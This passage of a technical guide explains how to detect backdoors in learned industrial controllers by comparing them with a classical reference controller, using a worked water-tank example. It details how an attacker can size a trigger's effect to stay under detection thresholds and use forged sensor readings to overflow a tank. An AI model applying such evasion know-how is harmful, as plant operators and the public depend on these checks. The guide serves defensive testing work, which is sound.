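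The counts are high partly because any higher reward counted, however small the gain. In Mountain Car, reaching the hilltop one step sooner was enough. Many cases were also near-duplicates, and the 3,752 in Mountain Car came from only about 58 of the 100 intervals in its starting range. A plant tester should set a minimum loss that matters, such as 2 per cent of the daily electricity bill. The flaws were still real, because when He and colleagues retrained the agents on the challengers' better runs, the average reward rose in all five tasks and known safety failures fell by 74 to 100 per cent.

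Most plants involve chance, such as unpredictable demand, so a single pair of runs can be misleading. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues ran each agent five times from every starting state and reported a case only if a rank test found the challenger's lead significant at the 5 per cent level. They reported about 88 cases, compared with 1,739 in the version without wind. Giving both controllers the same random demand in each pair of rollouts reduces the noise further.

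### Comparing with independently trained policies

For the fourth step, the owner trains several clean policies with the same reward in a trusted simulator. If they diverge from the reference in the same way as the suspect controller, the divergence probably has a legitimate reason. Several policies are needed because training results vary a great deal, as the 50 training runs by Gu and colleagues showed. The tester can then check whether the suspect controller's action lies within the clean policies' usual spread. Suppose five clean policies command pump speeds between 70 and 85 per cent at 2 a.m., and between 38 and 46 per cent at noon. If the suspect controller commands 80 per cent, that is within their range at 2 a.m. but needs another explanation at noon.

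The challengers in DELTA would not serve this purpose, because they learn from recordings of the tested agent's behaviour. The most successful ones used a training method that keeps a policy close to the actions in its data. Such a challenger will tend to copy the attacker's action if the recordings contain the trigger, and otherwise will have learned nothing about the triggered states.

The clean policies may also receive readings that were not in their training data, such as an impossible combination from a forged sensor. Their actions may then be almost arbitrary and differ so widely that the comparison can't show whether the suspect controller's action is unusual. The tester can sometimes solve this problem by adding the suspicious pattern to many normal states and checking how each policy reacts. The clean policies' actions will probably vary, whereas a backdoor that drives the actuator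 to one fixed value will do so every time.

Disagreement is weaker evidence than agreement, since even clean policies may choose differently between two identical pumps. The step is also expensive. An owner with a trusted simulator and a good clean policy may not need to test the suspect controller, because the clean policy can replace it. The step makes most sense when the clean policies are good enough for comparison but clearly worse than the controller the owner bought.

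### The shape of the region

By the fifth step, few divergences should remain, so an engineer can examine each one. The engineer changes one reading at a time, keeps the rest fixed and notes where the learned controller's command changes. Legitimate causes usually act in one direction. For example, the controller should pump less as electricity gets more expensive. If it pumps at full speed when the price is between 17.2 and 17.4 cents, but at normal speed above and below that range, its behavior cannot be a legitimate response to price.

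Sharp edges are suspicious when they have no physical counterpart. Zhang and colleagues say that a correct controller for their linear systems changes its commands smoothly, and that hidden bugs usually cause breaks in the pattern. They did not measure this, and real plants also have legitimate breaks, such as the point where another compressor has to start. An engineer should therefore compare each edge with the plant's equipment, its alarm limits and the hours when the electricity price changes.

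A second warning sign is that a command depends on a variable with no physical bearing on it. For example, the temperature in the control room should not affect the speed of a pump on a hill. To test for this, the engineer can replace that one reading with values from other days and see whether the command changes. The dependence may still have an innocent cause. If demand always rose with outdoor temperature in the simulator, the network may have learned to use any temperature reading to forecast demand. That would normally change the commands slightly in many states, rather than strongly in a few as a trigger would.

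This step can miss a carefully designed backdoor. The attacker may build the trigger from level, outflow and hour, which all matter for pumping, and may give it gradual edges, although gradual edges also make the trigger easier to hit with random tests.

### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure, in which researchers insert backdoors into plant controllers and then look for them by comparison with a classical controller. The evidence for its parts comes from other settings. Guo and Huang, Yu and colleagues, and Plan2Cleanse studied real backdoors, but in games, simulated robots and a phone network, and none used a classical controller as the reference. DELTA compares two controllers, but the agents it tested had only ordinary flaws.

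*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack closer to one on a plant. The targeted neural network steers a wheeled robot towards a goal by setting the speeds of two wheels. A small second network multiplies both speeds by a number, which is 1 until the trigger appears. A classical steering controller could serve as the reference, but only in suitable states. If the multiplier falls to 0.4, a wheel that would otherwise run at half of its range shows a divergence of 0.3, while a stationary wheel shows none. Both wheel speeds would also change by the same factor, which an engineer might recognise in the fifth step.

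A convincing trial would need a fair number of both clean and backdoored controllers, and testers who do not know which is which. If the procedure raised no false alarms on 10 clean controllers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the researchers would have to test 59 clean controllers with no false alarms.

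## A worked test of a water tank controller

The following example applies the whole test to a single water tank. All of the tank's numbers are invented for illustration.

### The tank, the controllers and the trigger

The tank is 10 metres high and has a base of 500 square metres. At full speed, its pump delivers 1 cubic metre per second. If $u$ is the pump speed from 0 to 1 and $q$ is the town's demand in cubic metres per second, the level $h$ changes by

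$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{u-q}{500}$$

metres per second. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use the same water balance for a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments.

The reference is a proportional controller that aims for a level of 5 metres:

$$\rho(h)=0.5+0.2\,(5-h)$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The learned controller adds $0.3\,(1-2p)$ to this formula before applying the same limits. Here $p$ is the electricity price on a scale from 0 (cheapest) to 1 (most expensive), so the pump runs up to 0.3 faster when electricity is cheap and up to 0.3 slower when it is expensive.

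Reacting to the price in this way can save money. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, scheduled pumps using data from a German water supplier and saved up to 9 per cent compared with a schedule that ignored prices. An optimisation program produced the schedules, but a learned controller could make the same saving.

The attacker has added a backdoor that acts when the level is between 5.4 and 5.6 metres, the demand is between 0.40 and 0.45, and the price is between 0.54 and 0.56. The controller then adds 0.29 in place of the price term. The attacker chose 0.29 because it is just below 0.3, the largest difference the price can cause.

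| Level | Demand | Price | Reference | Learned controller | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 5.5 m | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 5.5 m | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Only the last row is a triggered state.

### Testing the raw divergence

The tester draws states uniformly, with levels from 4 to 6 metres and demand and price each from 0 to 1. The trigger covers a tenth of the level range, a twentieth of the demand range and a fiftieth of the price range, so a random state falls in it with probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001. By the hit-probability rule, testing about 30,000 states gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, with 3 hits expected.

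In a clean state, the divergence is $0.3\,\lvert 1-2p\rvert$. It exceeds 0.15 whenever the price is below 0.25 or above 0.75, which is half the time. A threshold of 0.15 therefore produces about 15,000 false alarms and 3 real hits. At ten minutes per alarm, an engineer would need 2,500 hours to review them. A threshold of 0.30 produces no alarms, because the price never causes a larger divergence and the backdoor keeps its divergence just below 0.30.

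| Threshold | Clean states above it | Triggered states above it | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15,000 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.06% |
| 0.28 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | no alarms |

No threshold works well. The share of alarms that are real is called the precision. It depends on the share $b$ of tested states that are triggered, the probability $t$ that a triggered state raises an alarm, and the probability $f$ that a clean state does:

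$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,t}{b\,t+(1-b)\,f}$$

With $b$ at 0.0001, $t$ at 1 and $f$ at 0.5, the precision is 0.0002, so about one alarm in 5,000 is real. When triggered states are this rare, the false-alarm rate $f$ affects precision far more than the detection rate $t$ does. Halving $t$ would roughly halve the precision, but reducing $f$ from 0.5 to 0.0001 would raise it to 50 per cent.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied this formula to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In one example, a medical test is 99 per cent accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, the same base rate as the tank's trigger, so only about 1 per cent of the people who test positive have the disease. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most people would stop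 trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false.

### Subtracting the price effect

The 15,000 false alarms have an obvious pattern, since they all occur at low or high prices. The three real hits occur at a price of about 0.55, where a clean controller would differ from the reference by only about 0.03. Residual modelling uses this pattern by subtracting the difference that the price explains:

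$$r=\pi-\rho-0.3\,(1-2p)$$

In every clean state, the residual $r$ is exactly 0. In the trigger region, the price term would have been about −0.03, so the residual is 0.29 + 0.03 = 0.32. Any threshold between 0 and 0.31 therefore separates the triggered states from the clean ones with no false alarms, even though the attacker's choice of 0.29 hid the backdoor among the raw differences.

The separation is perfect only because the price formula is perfect. A real controller would also respond to other variables. Kley-Holsteg found that water demand was the main influence on how well the pump schedules worked, so the tester would probably have to subtract a demand effect too.

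Suppose the formula leaves normally distributed noise in the residual, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.20, about 2 of the 30,000 states cause false alarms, and the precision is 61 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.10, about 1,365 states cause false alarms at the same threshold, and the precision falls to 0.2 per cent. Doubling the noise makes the alarms almost as useless as those from the raw divergence, so improving the formula may help the tester more than collecting more states.

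### What the backdoor does to the tank

A large residual shows that the controller behaves strangely, but not that it does damage. Suppose the demand is 0.425 and the price is 0.55. Without the backdoor, the level settles at 5.23 metres, where the pump speed equals the demand. If the level starts higher, it falls towards this value and enters the trigger band from above.

Inside the band, the backdoor makes the pump deliver more water than the town uses. At 5.5 metres, the pump delivers 0.69 cubic metres per second against a demand of 0.425, so the level rises by about 3 centimetres a minute. From there, the level leaves the band after 3 minutes, or after 6 if it started at the bottom of the band. Above 5.6 metres, the controller behaves normally again and the level starts to fall.

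The level then hovers around 5.6 metres while the price and demand stay within their bands. If the controller updates once a minute, the pump speed jumps from about 0.35 to 0.67 and back roughly every four minutes. The tank is in no danger, but the pump may wear faster. Urbina and colleagues avoided a more extreme version of this on their test plant because rapidly switching the pumps on and off would have damaged them.

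An attacker who wants to do more can drop the level condition, so that the backdoor adds 0.29 at any level. The level then settles where

$$0.5+0.2\,(5-h)+0.29=q$$

For a demand of 0.425, this gives 6.83 metres. The level rises by 1.6 metres, most of it within the first hour, but remains far below the top of the 10-metre tank. The clean controller produces higher levels in normal operation. For example, it fills the tank to 8 metres when electricity is cheapest and demand is 0.2.

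Dropping the level condition also makes the backdoor easier to find. The trigger now covers 0.001 of the tested states instead of 0.0001, so 3,000 samples give a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

### A backdoor that overflows the tank

To overflow the tank, the backdoor has to keep the pump running as the level rises. Suppose it sets the pump to a constant speed of 0.6 whenever the price and demand are in their bands. The level then never settles. Rice and Cooper describe the same behaviour in a pumped tank, which has no natural balance point when the controller's output is constant. With a demand of 0.425, the level rises by 1.26 metres an hour and reaches the top in just under four hours.

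| Level | Reference | Backdoor | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 m | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 6 m | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 m | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 m | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Between 4 and 6 metres, the divergence never exceeds the 0.30 that the price can cause. The harmful commands stand out only above 6 metres, where the tester took no samples. The tester should have sampled there too, since even the clean controller sometimes fills the tank to 8 metres. A simulated run of a few days with varying prices and demand would have shown the tank reaching these levels.

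If the tester instead samples levels from 0 to 10 metres, a threshold of 0.30 works for the raw divergence, because no clean state exceeds it and the backdoor exceeds it at every level above 6 metres. These triggered states make up 0.0004 of the wider range, so about 7,500 samples give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With the residual, the tester would have caught this backdoor even in the original sample, because the residual exceeds 0.20 from about 5.35 metres upwards.

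### The trade between concealment and harm

The two versions without a level condition differ in whether they follow the reference. The reference lowers its command by 0.2 for every metre that the level rises. A backdoor that stays within 0.3 of the reference at every level has to lower its command too, and at a demand of 0.425 it cannot hold the level above 6.88 metres. If a backdoor adds a constant $c$ to the reference's command, the final level is $c/0.2$ metres above the reference's, as long as the pump has not reached a limit. Keeping $c$ within the range of normal differences therefore limits the harm.

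Earlier research on attacks against control systems supports this conclusion. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) studied an attacker who replaces a controller's commands in a linear plant with random noise. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than guessing, and they define levels of stealth for attacks that are only hard to detect. For each level, they derive a limit on how much the attack can degrade the controller's estimate of the plant state, whichever detector the operator uses.

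Urbina and colleagues measured the tradeoff between false alarms and harm from undetected attacks in experiments. They assumed an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and always stays below it, which makes the detection rate zero by definition. So they measured how far an undetected attack can push the plant in a given time, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less harm at the same false alarm rate.

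In one experiment, an attacker targeted a tank that overflows at 1.1 metres and normally stops filling at 0.8. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, and succeeded if the real level was at least 0.3 metres higher when the reported level reached 0.8. A test that judged each reading separately let the tank overflow unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A test that added up small deviations over time prevented any overflow, with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

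This cumulative test is called CUSUM. It keeps a running total

$$S_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ S_k+\lvert r_k\rvert-\delta\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the residual at step $k$ and $\delta$ is slightly larger than its normal average size. In the invented tank, a threshold of 0.20 on each residual lets a backdoor add 0.19 indefinitely, which raises the level by 0.95 metres. With $\delta$ at 0.05 and an alarm when the total exceeds 1, the same backdoor raises the alarm at the eighth step. Only an addition of 0.05 or less can stay hidden for good, and it raises the level by at most 0.25 metres. To use this test, the tester needs consecutive states from a simulated run, since adding up residuals from unrelated random states has no such meaning.

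A more accurate model also limits what an attacker can do without being detected. Urbina and colleagues attacked the acidity control in the same plant. When the detector used a linear model, an undetected attacker could bring the pH below 5, low enough to damage the plant's membranes, in less than three minutes. With their most detailed nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes.

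The reference controller's design also matters, because an integral term removes the lasting error that a purely proportional controller leaves. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that an attacker who altered the commands could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz under proportional control, but under proportional-integral control the frequency returned to 60. The temporary deviation could still be large, and even a short one may damage generators. If the tank's learned controller included an integral term, it would bring the level back to 5 metres despite the added 0.29.

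### When small differences still cause harm

Harm is limited only while the reference can lower its command to offset the extra pumping. The reference stops the pump at 7.5 metres and cannot lower its command any further. A backdoor could act when demand is 0.1 and always pump 0.29 faster than the reference. Above 7.5 metres it would run the pump at 0.29, and the level would keep rising by 1.4 metres an hour. The tank would overflow less than two hours after the level passed 7.5 metres, although the divergence would never exceed 0.29. The same excess is harmless when demand is 0.425, because the town then uses more water than the pump delivers.

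Integrating plants are especially vulnerable to a small excess because it can accumulate. Control Engineering's *Fundamentals of integrating vs. self-regulating processes* defines an integrating process as one that accumulates its input and loses none of it on its own, and gives a water tank as an example. In the invented tank, the level feedback stops this accumulation. If the reference did not use the level and set the pump speed equal to the demand, a backdoor that added 0.29 would raise the level by 2.1 metres an hour, and a tank that started at 5 metres would overflow in under two and a half hours. The same problem arises with anything that builds up in a plant and that the reference does not measure, such as sediment or a chemical residue.

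Tight safety margins also weaken the protection. If the invented tank overflowed at 6.5 metres instead of 10, the backdoor without a level condition would flood it in a little over an hour. Some plants run close to their limits to save money. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor that normally operates at 2,700 kilopascals, has to shut down at 3,000, and is cheapest to run close to that limit. In their tests, attacks that stayed below the chosen alarm thresholds for 20 hours did not bring the reactor to an unsafe pressure, partly because the reactor responds slowly. A faster reactor or higher thresholds would have given the attacker more scope to raise the pressure.

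Forged readings can remove the limit, because the commands then no longer depend on the real level. Suppose the attacker freezes the reported level at 5.5 metres while price and demand are in their trigger bands. The original backdoor, including its level condition, stays active. The reference keeps calculating 0.40 and the learned controller keeps commanding 0.69, so the divergence stays at 0.29 while the real level rises by 1.9 metres an hour. Starting from 5.5 metres, the tank overflows in about 2.4 hours.

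The attacker may not be able to forge every reading the trigger uses. *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes backdoors in simulated robots that activate when one sensor reports a chosen value, such as a particular body angle. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that attackers on real systems can often manipulate only some of the inputs. An attacker who can forge only the tank's level has to wait until price and demand both match the trigger. If the two varied uniformly and independently, this would happen for about nine hours a year. If a match lasted only an hour, the level would reach 7.4 metres and the tank would not overflow.

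Forged readings can also cause harm without a backdoor. When Cárdenas and colleagues replaced the reactor's pressure reading with the sensor's minimum value, the controller closed a valve to raise the pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kilopascals after about 20 hours. A tank level reading frozen at 5 metres would make even the reference controller pump 0.5 against a demand of 0.425, overflowing the tank in about nine hours.

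A high-level alarm that uses the same sensor would not help. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that such fixed limits offer little or no protection when the reported state looks normal but the real state is not. A separate float switch near the top of the tank, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would stop the overflow whatever the controllers read.

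## Acting on the findings and stating what the test showed

A candidate region that remains after the sorting procedure may be a trigger region, a training error or a good decision that nobody understands yet. The tester has to find out which it is, and the owner has to decide whether the learned controller may run the plant.

### Following up a candidate region

The tester first reproduces the divergence by resending the same plant state and memory contents to the installed software. Before asking anyone about the region, the tester should save an unmodified copy of the controller's files, because a supplier update could remove the evidence.

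The test should cover the complete software, not only the network. Guo and Huang built some of their backdoors without any training by storing a second, malicious policy next to the normal one and adding an if-statement that switched to it when the trigger appeared. Inspecting the normal network's weights would not reveal such a backdoor.

The next step is a rollout in a trusted simulator, followed if possible by a test on a hardware rig. On a rig, the plant's real control computer runs the software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals. This test includes delays, rounding of readings and other effects that a pure simulation leaves out. If the divergence disappears on the rig, rounding may have destroyed a trigger that depends on exact digits. An attacker with access to the plant's network could still send those digits directly, so the tester should also try sending them over the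 network.

The tester then asks the supplier for a reason and checks whether it also holds in related states. If the supplier says the controller pumps harder at a price of 0.55 because demand usually rises soon afterwards, the controller should do much the same at 0.50 and 0.60. Asking about several regions at once, including some already explained, avoids revealing which one is under suspicion. Owners can secure the right to such answers in advance. Published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with domestic and foreign partner agencies, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features. Suppliers should also tell customers about any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action.

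Retraining the controller gives further evidence. The supplier retrains it several times with the same method and new random starting weights, and the owner does the same in a trusted simulator.

| In the supplier's simulator | In a trusted simulator | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Region returns | Region returns | The task rewards this behaviour, so a legitimate reason is likely |
| Region returns | Region absent | The supplier's simulator is poisoned or inaccurate in these states |
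| Region absent | Region absent | An accident of one training run, or someone altered the finished controller |

Retraining the suspect network does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Yu and colleagues directly retrained backdoored agents for the video game Pong, the agents' average score with the trigger present rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 without the trigger.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the controller

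The owner can accept the controller if an explanation correctly predicts its actions in fresh states and rollouts show no harm. If the region remains unexplained but looks like a training accident, the owner can restrict the controller by having the reference controller take over in that region and a margin around it. Rejection is appropriate when the evidence suggests intent, for example when the action is harmful, the region has narrow edges with no physical counterpart, and the region returns only in the supplier's simulator. If the supplier's explanation makes a prediction that proves wrong, that should also count against the controller.

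Restricting a small region usually costs little. Suppose the controller saves €10,000 a year, of which €100 comes from the region, and an overflow would cost €500,000. Restriction is worthwhile if the region's chance of causing an overflow within a year is above 100/500,000, or 0.02 per cent. Giving up the remaining €9,900 is worthwhile only if the rest of the controller has at least about a 2 per cent chance of causing one. A confirmed backdoor can easily raise the estimated risk to that level, because an attacker who planted one trigger may have planted others. The owner should then reject the whole controller, even if a restriction would block the known trigger.

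### Shadow running

In shadow running, the learned controller receives live readings and computes actions, but only the reference controller's actions reach the plant. This is a safe way to find errors in units, timing and sensor connections, but it is a weak test for backdoors. The plant enters only the states that the reference controller leads it to, and an attacker gains nothing by sending the trigger to a controller whose actions do not reach the plant.

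After acceptance, the learned controller can run the plant while the reference runs in shadow for continuous comparison. A PID reference then needs care, because its integral term keeps adding up the error while the learned controller holds the tank away from the loop's target. The incremental PID formula avoids this, but it shows only the disagreement since the last step, so the tester has to add up the differences over time to notice a slow drift.

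### What an action band costs

A band lets the learned controller act only within a distance $b$ of the reference. With all actions as shares of the actuator's range, the plant receives

$$u=\min\big(\rho+b,\ \max(\rho-b,\ \pi)\big)$$

If the reference controller commands 0.20 and the learned controller commands 0.75, a band of $b = 0.20$ around the reference command reduces the learned command to 0.40. The band blocks part of a backdoor's action, but it also removes part of the learned controller's benefit wherever the useful difference between the two commands is larger than $b$.

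The invented tank from the worked example shows how much. Its learned controller usefully differs from the reference by $x=0.3\,(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the electricity price from 0 to 1. Let $\tilde x$ be the part of $x$ that the band lets through. Compared with pumping the same water at the average price of 0.5, the saving is $\tilde x\,(0.5-p)$, which equals $x\tilde x/0.6$. If all prices are equally likely, and ignoring how the changed water level later affects the pump, the average share of the saving that remains is

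$$\tfrac{3}{2}\beta-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^3,\qquad \beta=\frac{b}{0.3}$$

for bands up to 0.3. The last column of the table gives the most that a backdoor can raise the level for good, $b/0.2$ metres, as long as the reference can still lower its command.

| Band | Share of the saving kept | Largest lasting rise in level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.25 m |
| 0.10 | 48% | 0.50 m |
| 0.15 | 69% | 0.75 m |
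| 0.20 | 85% | 1.00 m |
| 0.30 | 100% | 1.50 m |

Narrowing the band from 0.30 to 0.15 halves the possible rise but loses 31 per cent of the saving. The owner should set the upper side of the band to zero above 7.5 metres, because the reference controller has already stopped the pump at that level and can no longer offset an excess.

The owner can also centre the band on the reference plus the explained difference. In the invented tank, where the price explains the whole difference, a band of 0.05 would keep the whole saving, but the owner could instead add the price term to the reference and do without the network. With a real controller, such a band costs money only where the network has found an improvement that engineers cannot explain.

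### Switching to the reference

A third safeguard, known as the Simplex architecture, gives the learned controller full freedom until the plant approaches danger, then switches to the reference controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Lui Sha's 2001 article of the same name, state that reliability depends on a simple core component that secures the critical functions, and that the degree of diversity between components is not the key.

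Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A computer can quickly check that a list is in order, so it can use a fast, unverified program and fall back on a slow, verified one if the check fails. Nobody can check a pump speed this way, so the monitor instead checks whether the plant would still be within the safe controller's stability margin after the command. If it might not be, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command without verifying that it is correct. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a second controller that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the range that the second controller can stabilise.

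For the invented tank, the monitor can use the water level. At full pump speed and with no demand, the level rises by 0.12 metres a minute. If the monitor checks once a minute and the pump takes two minutes to stop, the reference controller has to take over by 9.64 metres to keep the level below 10. The clean learned controller never pumps the level above 9 metres, so this safeguard doesn't affect normal operation. With demand at 0.425, the backdoor that holds the pump at 0.6 would raise the level from 5 metres to 9.64 in about 3.7 hours. The reference controller would then stop the pump, and the level would fall by about 3 metres an hour.

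Simplex doesn't require anyone to explain a divergence. The safe controller also need not match the learned controller's performance, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. But the monitor doesn't detect harm that occurs while the plant stays within its safe range, such as wasted electricity or a pump that wears out from constant changes of speed. It also needs a level sensor whose readings the attacker cannot forge.

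The size of the safe range depends on the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a learned controller can operate only within the region from which the fallback can provably recover. For path-following mobile robots, they widened this region by switching between several fallback controllers according to the conditions. The robots remained safe when the team injected faults.

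Owners also have to decide when to switch back to the learned controller. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, criticise existing designs for never switching back after the danger has passed. When a backdoor is suspected, however, the better default is to stay on the reference controller until a person has found out why the switch happened. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level was normal, the backdoor could fill the tank again.

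The fallback must also be ready for use. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An automatic reference controller is therefore a better fallback than rules that operators apply by hand, provided that the plant runs on it regularly and engineers keep its tuning up to date.

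### Detecting backdoors during operation

The switch can also respond to suspicious actions, before the plant approaches its limits. Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard replaces suspicious actions with typical ones from clean runs. In the game Breakout, it raised a backdoored agent's average score from 33.1 to 517.8 when the trigger was present. However, it chooses each replacement by time step, without matching it to the current state. That would be risky in a plant. A classical controller could instead supply an action for the actual water level.

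Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of the triggered steps in one recent attack on Pong and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. A plant controller that acts once a minute would produce about 144 false alarms a day at that rate. If 1 step in 10,000 were triggered, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be real. Switching to the reference controller at every alarm would give up much of the learned controller's saving for little protection.

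### Official guidance

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to test AI systems on infrastructure built for testing. Operators should start with simple tests, move on to more realistic ones with hardware in the loop, and put the system into production only after sufficient testing. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the system's outputs fall below safety or performance limits.

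The agencies consider it vital to know in which states an AI system can fail and how its false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They are referring to the AI system's own results, but the same calculation applies to alarms raised by comparing two controllers. The guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe comparing controllers.

Later documents have not filled this gap. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in April that the US standards institute NIST was developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. They stress rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and resistance to attackers, but name no particular test. NIST also proposed adding advice on AI and machine learning to its main guide on industrial control security. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) appeared in September, with comments open until 30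 November. The main changes NIST lists include new material on water systems and network monitoring, but no test for learned controllers.

Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that an industry coalition asked in October for binding security standards for federal agencies' control systems. The coalition pointed to recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, so plant owners should fix such weaknesses before spending months looking for a backdoor.

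### The test report

A test report should let another engineer repeat the comparison and see which states the result covers. The following example is for the invented tank, with levels sampled over its full height.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | Version 4.2, with the checksum of the installed files; no random sampling |
| Reference | Proportional controller, target 5 m, gain 0.2 per metre, no memory |
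| Measurement | Pump speed command after both controllers' limits |
| Sampling distribution | Uniform and independent: level 0–10 m, demand 0–1 m³/s, price 0–1 |
| Number of states | 150,000 |
| Threshold | 0.20 of the pump's range, after subtracting the explained difference |
| Explanations accepted | Price effect of $0.3\,(1-2p)$, added before the pump's limits |
| States above the threshold | 3 |
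| Regions left over | One, near a level of 5.5 m, a demand of 0.42 and a price of 0.55 |
| Bound | At most 0.005% of states drawn this way exceed the threshold, at 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Sequences of readings, frozen sensors |
| Decision | Reject; the supplier gave no reason for the region |

The $3/n$ bound applies only when no state exceeds the threshold. With three states above it, the 3 becomes about 7.8, so the bound is about 0.005 per cent (7.8/150,000). If the test had found nothing, the result would read: "Of 150,000 states drawn uniformly from the stated ranges, none had an unexplained divergence above 0.20. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.002 per cent of states drawn this way have one." "No backdoor found" leaves out the threshold and the range of states, so a reader cannot tell how small a trigger the test might have missed.

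The bound also requires the tester to fix the explanations before drawing the states. If a new explanation comes up during the review, the tester should confirm it with a fresh sample before calculating the bound.

### When to repeat the test

The result applies to one version of the controller in one plant. The owner should repeat the test after every retraining or software update, even if the supplier describes the change as minor. The owner should also repeat it after a change of sensor, pump or electricity tariff, because such a change can alter the states the plant reaches and the legitimate reasons for divergence. If engineers retune the reference controller, they have to recalculate the threshold.

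Some controllers retrain daily, as the one in the commercial cooling trials did. With a PID reference, computing 150,000 divergences takes minutes, but reviewing the alarms takes much longer. The owner can shorten the review by using the last approved version as a second reference and examining only the states where the new version differs from it. An attacker could exploit this shorter review by changing the controller a little each day, so the owner should regularly repeat the full comparison with the classical controller, using newly drawn states each time.
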